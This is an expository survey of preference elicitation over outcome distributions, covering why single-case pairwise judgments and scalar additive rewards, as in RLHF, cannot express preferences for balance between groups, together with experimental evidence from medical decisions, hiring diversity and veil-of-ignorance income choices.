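# Eliciting Preferences over Population-Level Outcome Distributions

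## What judgments of single cases leave out

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they want from a decision or an institution, precisely enough to act on the answers. Health economists use it to advise on which treatments a public service should buy, and software developers use it to train language models. Most of the questions concern one case at a time. For example, a surgeon may say which of two patients should receive a kidney, or a rater may say which of two chatbot answers is better. Each reply is a single-case judgment, a person's verdict on one decision or on which of two decisions is better. The usual format is the pairwise comparison, in which respondents see two options and say which one they prefer.

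The systems that rest on these replies, however, decide thousands of cases. A policy is a rule or trained model that decides every case of some kind, and its outcome distribution is the pattern of results it produces across everyone it affects. People can care about features of that pattern, such as the overall error rate, the gap between groups, how unequal the results are, how much they vary from year to year, and whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Outcome-level elicitation shows people this pattern and asks them to judge the aggregate results of whole policies. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrast as one between means and ends. The question of whether patient A should come before patient B is about the mechanism, but people's ultimate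 preferences are about its results.

The contrast matters because some preferences about the whole population cannot be found by adding up answers about single cases. A small example is enough to prove this.

### Forty wrong refusals

An office screens 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. It can choose between two screening systems, each of which wrongly refuses 40 people. Under one system, 20 of the 40 are in group A and 20 are in group B (4% of each group). Under the other, 38 are in group A (7.6%) and 2 are in group B (0.4%). Many people would prefer the 20/20 system to the 38/2 system, and also to a 2/38 system, because they favour neither group and want the mistakes shared.

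We could try to express that wish as an additive objective, which scores a policy by summing a separate score for each case. Each wrong refusal would add *a* to the total in group A and *b* in group B, and a lower total would be better.

- Preferring 20/20 to 38/2 requires 20a + 20b < 38a + 2b, which simplifies to b < a.
- Preferring 20/20 to 2/38 requires 20a + 20b < 2a + 38b, which simplifies to a < b.

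No two numbers satisfy both conditions. If a equals b, all three systems tie at 40a. If a is larger, the 2/38 system comes out best, and if b is larger, the 38/2 system does. This is because the 20/20 system lies exactly halfway between the other two, so its summed score is always the average of theirs, and an average cannot beat both of the numbers it averages. Setting a separate value for each kind of applicant does not help as long as the people the systems refuse within a group are otherwise alike.

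Asking more people does not help either, because none of the files contain the figures 38 and 2. A respondent who reads the file of one wrongly refused applicant from group A sees the same file and the same mistake whichever system made the decision.

A score that captures a preference over distributions has to depend on the whole distribution. Economists call a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one number for ranking distributions a social welfare function. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) lists three standard ones: the sum of everyone's utilities (utilitarian welfare), the smallest utility (Rawlsian welfare, or maximin, after the philosopher John Rawls) and the product of the utilities (Nash welfare). *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) uses a more flexible formula, the generalized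 Gini function. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best, multiplies them by weights that shrink as the outcomes improve, and adds the results. Nearly equal weights bring it close to the utilitarian sum, and putting almost all the weight on the worst outcome brings it close to maximin. It also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it is smaller than the gap between them.

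Treating each group's wrong refusals as its outcome, the three systems compare as follows (lower is better throughout).

| Score | 20/20 | 38/2 | 2/38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wrong refusals | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fixed prices, a = 2 and b = 1 | 60 | 78 | 42 |
| Refusals in the worse-treated group | 20 | 38 | 38 |
| Gini weights, 2/3 on the worse-treated group and 1/3 on the other | 20 | 26 | 26 |
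| Sum of squared refusals | 800 | 1,448 | 1,448 |

The Gini weights avoid the contradiction because they depend on a group's rank, not its name, so the heavy weight falls on group A under one lopsided system and on group B under the other. Of the properties people may care about, the overall error rate is the easy one because it is the number of errors divided by the number of cases. Adding up errors in this way does not give the gap between groups, the variance of the yearly results, or the chance of a correlated failure, in which many cases go wrong together.

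### From comparisons to a summed score

The additive form is the ordinary product of preference learning, as the training of language models shows. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see a prompt *x* with two candidate responses, *y* and *z*, and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function *r* that gives every pair of prompt and response a single number. The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the numbers to the choices:

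probability that an annotator prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,z)))

Annotators are equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal scores, and they choose a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. Finally, the developers train the language model to maximise the expected value of *r* over the prompts it will receive, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

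An expected value over prompts is a sum weighted by each prompt's frequency, and the drift penalty is also an average of per-prompt penalties. The objective therefore doesn't depend on how the response to one prompt relates to the responses to others. The same procedure could be applied to the screening office, with applicants' files as prompts and "approve" or "refuse" as responses. If annotators think all wrong refusals are equally bad, the reward model will penalize each one equally, and the 20/20 and 38/2 systems will receive the same score.

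Halpern and colleagues are mainly concerned with disagreement among annotators, which has to be resolved somehow to produce a single reward and is usually treated as noise. The loss of balance in the screening example is a separate problem. It would remain even with one annotator who made no mistakes, because the procedure assumes that the better of two answers to a prompt stays better regardless of how the model answers other prompts (the section on language models states this assumption formally).

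### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a far more general version of the 20/20 result for reinforcement learning. In this setting, a program receives a reward after each action and learns a policy that maximizes the expected total, with later rewards discounted. The reward is usually scalar (a single number) and Markovian (dependent on the current state and action, not on the history).

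Suppose a designer cares about several quantities, each with its own reward, and let J₁, J₂, … be a policy's expected totals of those rewards. A multi-objective goal is any rule that ranks policies by these totals. Skalse and Abate's first theorem is that one scalar Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum, w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …, with fixed weights. The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions given less weight. The expected total of any reward is a linear function of those frequencies, and if such a function depends on them only through the J's, it must also be linear in the J's. In the screening office, the J's are the two groups' refusals with a minus sign and the weights are *a* and *b*, so the same contradiction follows.

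Several natural goals fail the test:

- maximin, which ranks policies by their worst total;
- lexicographic goals, which consult a second quantity only to break ties on the first;
- goals that count how many totals reach a set threshold;
- goals that maximise one quantity once another has reached a minimum.

The exceptions are degenerate cases. Maximin can be expressed, for instance, when the same quantity is the lowest under every policy. If group A did worse whatever the office chose, the office would only need to minimise group A's refusals. Skalse and Abate note a similarity to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955: if the expected utilities of a group's members determine the group's expected utility, then the group's utility must be a linear combination of the members' utilities.

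Their second theorem concerns risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected benefit for less uncertainty. A cautious designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, one that flattens as its input grows, such as a logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate show that switching to a second reward cannot produce the same effect. If two rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions alike, and the discount factor is at least 0.5 (in practice it is typically 0.9 or more), then one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This rules out the exponential, isoelastic and quadratic functions standard in economics.

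Skalse and Abate use "express" to mean that the reward ranks all policies correctly. If it only had to rank the right policy first, the problem would be trivial, because any fixed policy that does not randomise is the best under some reward. For the 20/20 system, that reward could give one point for every decision that matches the system's. But a designer who can write that reward already has the system. Training in complicated settings also seldom reaches the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters.

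The theorems also limit only scalar rewards, not machine learning in general. Designers can train a policy directly on a welfare function, as Siddique and colleagues do with the Gini function and *FairDICE* (2025) does with concave functions of each total.

Anyone who wants balance also has to say over what period. Imagine that the office tosses a coin every January to choose between the 38/2 and 2/38 systems. In the long run each group averages 20 wrong refusals a year, but every year is lopsided. The office scores as perfectly balanced if the penalty applies to long-run averages, but no better than 38/2 if it applies to each year's results. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish these two ways of scoring from a third, which scores each step separately. When utility is linear, meaning that it is a sum of the attributes with fixed weights, the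 same policy is best under all three. Otherwise the best policy can differ. They add that one problem may need several periods at once, as when a toxic substance harms a worker through a single day's dose, the month's total and the average over years.

### Running totals and additive wishes

The proof about the 40 refusals assumes that the penalty for a mistake stays fixed. Suppose the penalty instead rises by odd numbers within each group, with 1 for the first wrong refusal, 3 for the second, 5 for the third, and so on. Twenty refusals then total 400, thirty-eight total 1,444, and two total 4. The 20/20 system scores 800 and the 38/2 system 1,448, matching the squared scores in the table. Each score is still a sum over cases, but the penalty for each case now depends on how many wrong refusals its group has already had. A single-case question can include this count by stating that the office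 has already wrongly refused 30 people from group A and 2 from group B before asking how bad one more wrong refusal from group A would be.

Alamdari and colleagues develop this repair for reinforcement learning. They argue that fairness over time depends on history. If two countries each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months, it matters whether both get 10,000 a month or one gets its whole share before the other gets any. They therefore add a memory to the state. In one simulation, a bank lends to two groups, the memory counts the loans to each group, and the reward at every step is minus the difference between the two counts. Because the state includes the counts, this is an ordinary reward that standard algorithms can learn from. Alamdari and colleagues also prove the conditions under which the repair works perfectly. The record of how everyone is doing must take only finitely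 many values, and a finite memory must be able to keep it up to date. Unbounded totals don't meet these conditions, although a program can still store them over a limited run.

In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) show how storing each person's total makes learning harder. The number of possible values of each total grows in proportion to time, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people, until learning breaks down. They propose discounting past totals. If a step can bring a person at most 1 unit and each step shrinks the old total to 90%, the total never exceeds 10. This changes the fairness goal, since old imbalances are gradually forgiven, but Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological evidence that people judge this way. They also doubt that perfect memory is always fair, because someone who arrives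 late could claim nearly everything until the totals are level. Totals also make the question harder for human respondents. To judge one more refusal against a tally of 30 and 2, they have to think about the whole distribution, so they are effectively answering an outcome-level question.

Many preferences need no such repair because they are additive from the start. If someone wants fewer deaths on a waiting list and does not mind whose, a sum captures that preference fully. Even concern for the worse-off can be additive. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, contrasts the utilitarian function, which adds up people's lifetime well-being, with prioritarian functions, which apply a concave function to each person's well-being before adding. A prioritarian sum gives more weight to gains for the badly off without comparing people with each other. In the screening office, it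 would rank outcomes the same way as a plain sum if the applicants start out equally well off, since each of them is either refused or not and every refusal does the same damage. Preferences about how groups compare are the ones that are hard to express as a sum.

Linearity at one level also does not guarantee linearity at another. Zilberstein and colleagues fit linear utilities to system-level results of heart allocation, which include equity and deaths on the waiting list. A fixed weight on a count, such as deaths, gives every case the same value. But if an attribute is a gap between groups, the utility is not a sum over patients, even though it is linear in the attributes.

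### Where the respondent stands

Respondents who judge a whole distribution may be among the people in it, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise when they compare two chatbot answers. They can answer as outside observers with nothing to gain or lose. They can answer from behind a veil of ignorance, choosing for a group without knowing which position in it they will hold. Or they can answer as people who have lived under the rule and know how it treated them. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-Thinking 'The Different Perspectives That can be Used When Eliciting Preferences'*, distinguish such positions in health surveys by who uses a treatment, who pays for it, who assesses its value, and whether the illness has already struck. They argue that a judgment about how society should be run requires an assessor detached from the roles of user and payer.

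The veil reintroduces self-interest as personal risk. A person who equalises incomes from behind it may be showing inequality aversion (a willingness to give up some total benefit to have it spread more evenly) or only a fear of ending up with the lowest income.

Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, compared positions close to these in an experiment with 192 students at a German university. The task was to divide 180 units among three "stakeholders", whose unequal endowments averaged 40 units. Stakeholders chose without knowing which endowment was theirs. Detached observers had a fixed endowment and a fixed fee. Other spectators also received a fixed fee, but the experimenters gave each of them a low, middle or high endowment like the stakeholders'. Since the starting inequality was arbitrary, the obvious impartial choice was to bring each stakeholder to 100 units.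 Detached observers did so in 68% of their decisions, stakeholders in 57%, and the other spectators in 54%.

Aguiar and colleagues attribute the veiled stakeholders' departures from equality partly to risk attitudes, because stakeholders who said they were more willing to take risks chose more unequal divisions, while observers and spectators showed no significant link. But the samples of observers and spectators may have been too small to show an effect. The study had only 42 people in each of those roles, compared with 156 stakeholders, and the estimated effect of risk attitude on the decision to depart from equality was 0.17 for stakeholders, 0.14 for spectators and 0.11 for observers.

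The spectators' bias towards stakeholders in their own position is more striking, since their pay did not depend on the division. When they departed from equality, spectators with a low endowment gave the low-endowed stakeholder about 20 units more than detached observers did, and those in the middle and high positions favoured their counterparts by about 18 and 7 units.

People who have lived under a rule usually also have a stake in it. *Spectators versus stakeholders with or without veil of ignorance* describes an experiment in which spectators and, to a lesser extent, veiled stakeholders tended to reward talent once everyone had a guaranteed minimum. When the experimenters lifted the veil, most players chose, or switched to, whichever criterion paid them best. But people who have lived under a rule also know things that an observer doesn't. An applicant from group B who has dealt with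 the 38/2 office knows what its delays and letters are like, but also knows that a move to 20/20 would raise group B's wrong refusals from 2 to 20.

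## Doctors deciding for one patient and for many

The example of the 40 refusals proves that single-case answers can miss a preference, but it doesn't establish whether people answer differently when asked about many cases instead of one. Medicine is a natural place to check because practice guidelines are based on results for groups of patients, while a doctor treating a patient decides for one. Doctors often depart from the guidelines, and in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, DeKay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) raise the possibility that people think about individuals and groups differently.

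The physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky reported such a difference in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990. Some respondents read a problem about one patient, and others read the same problem about a group of comparable patients. Physicians answered some problems and students answered others. In the "adverse-outcomes" scenario, a woman with a blood condition could receive a treatment that was risky but beneficial on average. Students who considered one woman were more likely to recommend it than those who considered many women.

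DeKay, Hershey and colleagues (2006), in *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?*, put this gap at a Cohen's f² of 0.045. Cohen's f² is the variation a factor explains divided by the variation it leaves unexplained. If two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, an f² of 0.045 means that the shares answering yes differ by at most about 21 percentage points.

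In 1992 Redelmeier and Tversky found that physicians and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment to a patient with chronic knee pain when they considered a series of treatments rather than only one. Repeating the treatment for one patient therefore made the risk more acceptable, whereas increasing the number of patients in the 1990 scenario had made it less acceptable.

### One coin toss and a hundred

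According to a published reply to the 1990 paper, part of the gap is rational, because a gamble repeated many times has a different spread of results from a gamble taken once. In its example, a coin toss pays $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. One toss is worth $25 on average, but the player has a 50% chance of losing money.

Over 100 tosses, a player who gets H heads gains 100H − 50(100 − H), or 150H − 5,000 dollars. The average gain is $2,500. The player loses money overall only with 33 heads or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 series. In about 96% of series, the player gets between 40 and 60 heads and wins between $1,000 and $4,000.

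| | One toss | 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $25 | $2,500 |
| Standard deviation | $75 | $750 |
| Standard deviation divided by average | 3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of losing money | 50% | 0.04% |

A cautious person can therefore refuse one toss and accept a hundred without changing how they value money. Many people do choose this way. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* lists eight studies in which people accepted favourable bets more readily when they would play them several times.

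The economist Paul Samuelson thought the pattern could still be a mistake. In 1963 he described a lunch colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but would have taken a hundred such bets. Someone who would refuse a single bet regardless of earlier wins and losses would refuse the hundredth. That makes the ninety-ninth bet the last one, so they would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. The argument fails for someone who would take another bet when $2,000 ahead, and economists and psychologists have continued to debate it.

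A more basic problem with the reply as an explanation of the 1990 result is that it predicts a gap in the opposite direction. If treating many women is like tossing the coin many times, the risky treatment should look better for the group, but the students found it more attractive for the single woman.

The comparison also assumes that one patient's gain can make up for another's loss. If 100 people each toss the coin once, their combined winnings have the same narrow spread as one player's hundred tosses, but about 50 of them lose $50. In a medical example from DeKay and colleagues, five patients each gain ten years of life and five others each lose two. The net gain is 40 years, but the five who lost years are not compensated. DeKay and colleagues trace this objection to a 1990 letter by David Asch, one of the 2006 paper's authors, and add that it is controversial because cost-effectiveness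 analysis in health care routinely sums gains and losses across patients.

### The replications

In 2000, DeKay, Nickerson and colleagues gave the adverse-outcomes scenario to members of the public, and the gap nearly disappeared. The effect size was 0.0035, which for two equal groups means a difference of at most about 6 percentage points. After they improved the wording of the answers, respondents were slightly more likely to recommend treatment for the group than for the individual. Other researchers had also found no significant difference. For example, Hux, Levinton and Naylor found in 1994 that physicians were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a guideline.

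In the 2006 study's subtler task, DeKay and colleagues asked 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates to imagine a new strain of flu that would infect 600 of every 1,000 people. Nine vaccines would lower that number, but each caused some adverse reactions, which the instructions described as twice as bad as the flu. The best vaccine left 150 people with flu and 50 with a reaction, and the worst left 250 with flu and 150 with a reaction. Participants ranked ten cards, one for each vaccine and one for no vaccine, from best to worst. Half did so for one patient and half for 1,000.

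The no-vaccine card had an average rank of 8.39 out of 10 among people choosing for one patient and 8.18 among people choosing for 1,000, a difference that was not significant. The study had a 78% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one from 1990. Every vaccine ranked above no vaccine on average, and more than half of the participants put the no-vaccine card last, which may have left little room for a difference to appear. But the result was the same among the 73 people who did not put it last (6.14 for one patient and 5.97 for 1,000).

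Participants also remained cautious when deciding for many patients. On the scale printed on the cards, replacing a case of flu with a reaction moves a patient down as far as preventing a case of flu moves a patient up. Participants nevertheless gave reactions about 1.6 times the weight of prevented cases, and the weights did not differ significantly between one patient and 1,000. If they had treated the 1,000 patients like 1,000 coin tosses, the extra weight on harm should have shrunk.

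The format of the numbers mattered more than the number of patients. Some cards gave percentages and others gave counts of people. Among participants choosing for 1,000 patients, the no-vaccine card ranked 7.54 with percentages and 8.79 with counts, so counts made vaccination look better. Among those choosing for one patient, the format made no difference. Studies that compare individual and group questions could therefore mistake an effect of format for an effect of the number of patients, because people naturally describe one patient's prospects as a probability and a group's as a count. Redelmeier and Tversky had changed both the format and the number of patients at once. However, the test of whether format mattered more for groups fell short of significance (p = 0.09).

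DeKay and colleagues also asked the undergraduates to predict how their judgments would change if they switched between considering one patient and considering many. Of 48 who had ranked the cards for one patient, 25 thought that going without a vaccine would look worse for 1,000 patients, and 8 thought it would look better. The actual rankings did not match these predictions, so asking people how their judgment would change is evidently a poor substitute for asking them both questions.

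The evidence still supports an effect of repetition on a single person's gains and losses, in money and probably in health, although the health part rests on the one knee-pain study. The reversal between one patient and many failed to replicate in the adverse-outcomes scenario, which leaves open whether it holds in Redelmeier and Tversky's other scenarios. DeKay and colleagues think people apply their decision for one patient to the whole group because they are unwilling to offset one patient's harm against another's benefit. In support, they cite a 2005 study by DeKay and Kim, in which people found a repeated gamble less appealing when they thought its outcomes could not be pooled, as with frequent-flier miles credited to different accounts, than when they thought the outcomes could be pooled.

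They concede that another account fits equally well, in which people judge the outcome for each patient and then add up the judgments. That objective would be additive, and single-case questions would be enough to find it. But the flu problem gave people little reason to want a non-additive objective. All 1,000 patients were alike, every vaccine went to everybody, and the group's results were the individual's chances multiplied by 1,000. Since the patients were not divided into groups, nobody could prefer that the reactions be spread evenly between two groups.

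The Association for Psychological Science's *Medical Resources Allocated Equally Across Groups, but More Efficiently Across Individuals* describes experiments in which people allocated hypothetical transplant organs. When patients were presented as groups, people tended to divide the organs equally between the groups and ignore the chances of success. They paid more attention to those chances when patients were presented as individuals. Gretchen Chapman, the senior researcher, points out that public policies set priorities for groups, while allocation often happens patient by patient.

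### Hiring one person or a whole team

Diversity in hiring is a cleaner example of a feature that belongs only to the set, since a single employee cannot be diverse. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,509 people. In the first, participants imagined hiring for a technology company with five open roles, and filled either one role or all five. Each role had three candidates, described by a photograph, their latest job and their years of experience. In four of the roles, one candidate was a woman with a middling amount of experience. The fifth had only men, to disguise the purpose of the study.

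People who filled one role chose a woman 7.4% of the time, and people who filled all five did so 18.0% of the time. A team of five therefore averaged 0.9 women when one person picked it, and would have averaged fewer than 0.4 if five people had each picked one member. Chang and colleagues call this difference the isolated choice effect. Two of the later experiments had real consequences. In one, participants hired graduate students for a business competition that the researchers then held, and earned a dollar if their team won. In the other, they recommended speakers for an academic conference.

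The table gives the share of choices that went to women. The two rows about the company's existing staff come from the *Online Supplement for "The Isolated Choice Effect"*.

| Task | Choosing one person | Choosing the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Technology staff, first experiment | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school English course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Technology staff, with a question about diversity afterwards | 15.3% | 21.1% |
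| Technology staff, no mention of diversity | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Technology staff, "The company strongly values diversity" | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| Leader of a competition team | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Conference speakers | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Technology staff, 48% of employees are women | 15.7% | 30.5% |
| Technology staff, 19% of employees are women | 33.3% | 29.2% |

In a further experiment, people who filled one role also made four unrelated choices, such as picking a pen. They still hired fewer women (11.7%) than people who filled all five roles (21.1%), so fatigue does not explain the difference.

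The effect does not extend reliably to age. Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli (2023), in *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire*, ran five similar experiments with 4,096 people, replacing the women with candidates in their sixties and early seventies. In the first, people chose older candidates 6.6% of the time when filling one role and 11.8% when filling the whole team. But the effect appeared in only two of the five experiments and disappeared when the results were pooled. Making the older candidates as experienced as their strongest rivals helped far more, raising their share from 6.1% to 28.4% in the second experiment. Either the participants cared less about a mix of ages than about a mix of men and women, or prejudice against older workers outweighed their wish for a mix of ages.

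### Why a set gets a different answer

One possible explanation is that the two groups of respondents are answering different questions. Someone offered a hundred coin tosses faces different prospects from someone offered one, so the two can choose differently without being inconsistent. The same may be true of the business competition, which produced the largest gap. People who hired the whole team knew that only the leader could be a woman, because all the candidates for the other two places were men. People who hired only the leader had no say over those two places. The experiment on school authors is less open to this explanation, because everyone saw the same 25 names and ranked a top five in their heads. Some then reported all five, and others reported only the name at a rank the researchers picked at random. The gap was only 5.5 percentage points and barely significant (p = 0.047),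 although the task differed in other ways too.

Chang and colleagues favour the explanation that people who choose one employee value diversity but don't think of it. Participants who filled one role rated how much they had considered diversity at 3.3 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for those who filled all five, and the difference in hiring disappeared once the researchers controlled for these ratings. However, participants gave the ratings after choosing, and may have inferred them from their choices. The experiment with the sentence about the company's values avoids this problem, since that sentence raised both groups to about 37%. But participants also learned from it what their employer wanted, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from being reminded of diversity and how much from obedience.

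The remaining explanation is that people have a preference about the set as a whole, which a question about one case cannot reveal. A reversed version of the first experiment supports this explanation. When most of the candidates were women, people who filled all the roles chose more men than did people who filled only one. A fixed preference for hiring women could not produce both results, just as a fixed penalty per refusal could not express the preference for balance.

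The strongest evidence comes from the people who filled a single role after reading a few facts about the company. All of them were told what share of its employees were women, which prompted them to think about the mix. They chose a woman 33.3% of the time when the share was 19%, and 15.7% when it was 48%. Chang and colleagues attribute this too to attention, arguing that a low figure makes diversity stand out. A simpler reading is that one more woman matters more to people when there are few. If so, a question about a single case can reveal a preference about the mix once it states the current totals, much as a running tally of refusals would.

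But if the wish applied to the whole company, people who filled all the roles should have reacted to the same figures. They did not, choosing 29.2% women at the company with few women and 30.5% at the other. They seem to have balanced the team they were choosing and ignored the workforce it would join. Anyone who asks people about sets must therefore decide which set to show them, since a company could hire a series of balanced teams and still have an unbalanced staff.

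These experiments also don't show why people want a mixed team. Chang and colleagues mention that people may expect it to perform better, feel a moral duty to diversify, or fear looking prejudiced. The last motive would add another difference between choosing one person and choosing several, because hiring five men in a row might make someone look prejudiced in a way that hiring one man wouldn't.

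## Choosing an income distribution without knowing one's place in it

The hiring experiments could not show why people wanted a mixed team, and motives are just as hard to infer when people choose between income distributions. Someone who votes for a more equal society may object to inequality or may expect to be poor. The veil of ignorance is meant to rule out the second motive by having people choose without knowing their own place in the distribution. Harsanyi and Rawls both used it in their arguments but disagreed about what people would choose. Experimenters have since tried to settle the question by having participants choose under these conditions and paying them according to their choices.

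### Average utility or the worst-off

Harsanyi made his argument in papers of 1953 and 1955. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. A moral judgment about a society has to be impartial.
2. People choose impartially if they have an equal chance of ending up in the place of each of the society's n members.
3. A rational person who knows the chances maximises expected utility.
4. With a chance of 1/n for each place, expected utility is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the society's average utility. The chooser therefore picks the society where that average is highest.

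Rawls reached a different conclusion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

1. People behind the veil know nothing about their own talents, tastes or social position, and may not know the odds of each position either.
2. They do know that they will need what Rawls calls primary social goods (rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth), whatever they turn out to want from life.
3. Going without these goods could ruin a life, and a further advantage is not worth that risk.
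4. They therefore pick the society in which the worst-off members do best. Rawls calls this rule the difference principle, and applies it only once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) gave participants a practice problem, reported in *Choosing Justice*, that shows how the two rules can disagree. The table lists the problem's four possible distributions of yearly household income, in thousands of dollars, from the richest class to the poorest. The last three columns can be calculated from the others if each class contains a fifth of the households.

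| | Richest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Poorest | Average income | Average of the average and lowest incomes | Sure income as good as a random place, if utility is the logarithm of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 32 | 27 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 21.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Distribution 2 | 28 | 22 | 20 | 17 | 13 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| Distribution 3 | 31 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 14 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 20.4 |
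| Distribution 4 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18.2 | 16.6 | 18.0 |

Distribution 4 is best for the worst-off, and distribution 1 has the highest average income. But Harsanyi's rule ranks distributions by average utility, and an extra dollar probably raises a poor household's utility more than a rich one's. If utility is the logarithm of income, distribution 3 is best, because its average income is only slightly lower than distribution 1's and its poorest households are better off.

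In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2007) show that the two rules can be combined. They represent the chooser's ignorance as the set of all possible odds of being each person. Under their strictest assumptions, the chooser ranks societies by a weighted average of Harsanyi's score and Rawls's. If the weights are equal and incomes stand in for utilities, this average also selects distribution 3.

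### Groups of five

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether people behind a veil of ignorance would agree on a rule, and whether they would choose Rawls's. The researchers expected them to agree on a compromise that gave some weight to the poor and some to everyone else. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's book covers the larger series of experiments that followed, with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

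Each group had five students, who read a booklet describing four rules:

- maximise the lowest income (Rawls's rule);
- maximise the average income (the experimenters' version of Harsanyi's rule);
- maximise the average income, provided that nobody falls below a floor, which the group sets;
- maximise the average income, provided that the gap between the richest and the poorest stays within a limit, which the group also sets.

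In the basic version, the students had to pass a test on the rules and then apply them individually in four practice choices. After each choice, they drew a slip of paper that assigned them to an income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income. Then they discussed which rule to adopt as a group, and could propose their own rules. The discussion lasted about 25 minutes on average and ended only when all five voted to end it. Adopting a rule also required a unanimous secret ballot.

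The group's payment depended on a set of pay schedules that the students had not seen. If the students agreed on a rule, the experimenters drew one of the schedules that satisfied it and randomly assigned each student to one of that schedule's five income classes. If they did not agree, the experimenters drew from all the schedules.

Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. The seven failures were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters ended the session at the first deadlock instead of letting the discussion resume. Including some groups that decided by majority vote, 81 groups chose a rule. About 78% of them chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, ten groups chose to maximise average income without a minimum, and one chose to maximise the lowest income.

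This is strong evidence that students in this situation favour an income floor, but weaker evidence against either philosopher. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested Harsanyi's rule as a rule about average income. In their practice problem, a group that sets a floor of $14,000 gets distribution 3, which also maximises average utility if utility is logarithmic. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also cite Roger Howe and John Roemer's 1981 theoretical result that moderately risk-averse people behind a veil would settle on a floor. The groups may therefore have been doing roughly what Harsanyi predicted.

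Rawls's argument depends on how bad the worst position is, and participants in the laboratory had only small sums at stake. At the practice rate of pay, the poorest class earns $1.20 under distribution 1 and $1.50 under distribution 4. The stakes in the group stage were higher but still small. In some versions, the experimenters tried to make the worst outcome more salient by lowering the practice floors, or by crediting students with $40 and presenting the results as losses. The count of one group in 81 includes these versions, so the changes did little to increase support for Rawls's rule. But losing part of $40 is much less serious than losing one's liberty or livelihood.

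The philosopher R. M. Hare had already argued that Rawls's fears justify only a guaranteed minimum. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but they don't give up everything else to make the worst outcome as good as possible. Once the worst-off have an acceptable standard of living, people behind the veil could accept a small loss for them in exchange for a large gain for those who are better off, which Rawls's rule forbids.

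### How many people choose the worst-off rule

Most later experiments asked individuals instead of groups. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) found in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* that only a minority followed Rawls. Hörisch (2008), the working paper of the same title, reports that students at the University of Mannheim decided how much of €12 the person in one position should transfer to the person in another. A random draw then assigned the student and another participant to the two positions. Half of every transfer was lost, so transferring €4 left €8 and €2, and transferring €8 left €4 each. Transfers above €8 were allowed but reduced both the total and the lower payment. Of the 131 students, 18 (13.7%) chose the equal split, which maximises the lower payment, and 36 transferred nothing, which maximises the total.

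*Justice, What Money Can Buy*, by Teng, Wang and Yang, cites that result and an even lower figure, 9%, from a 2005 article by Stefan Traub and others. The 2003 working paper of that study, *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding*, by Traub, Seidl and colleagues, also reports poor support for leximin, and much better support for expected utility. Leximin is a version of the worst-off rule that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person.

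Observers with no place in the society are somewhat more favourable to Rawls's rule. In *Doing Rawls Justice*, Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) asked people to imagine advising a society as outsiders and to rate nine income distributions from 0 to 10. Each distribution came with its average income, the poverty line and the ratio between the top and bottom fifths. Most people weighed several principles at once, but a considerable minority, 20% according to Teng and colleagues, ranked the distributions in the order Rawls's rule implies.

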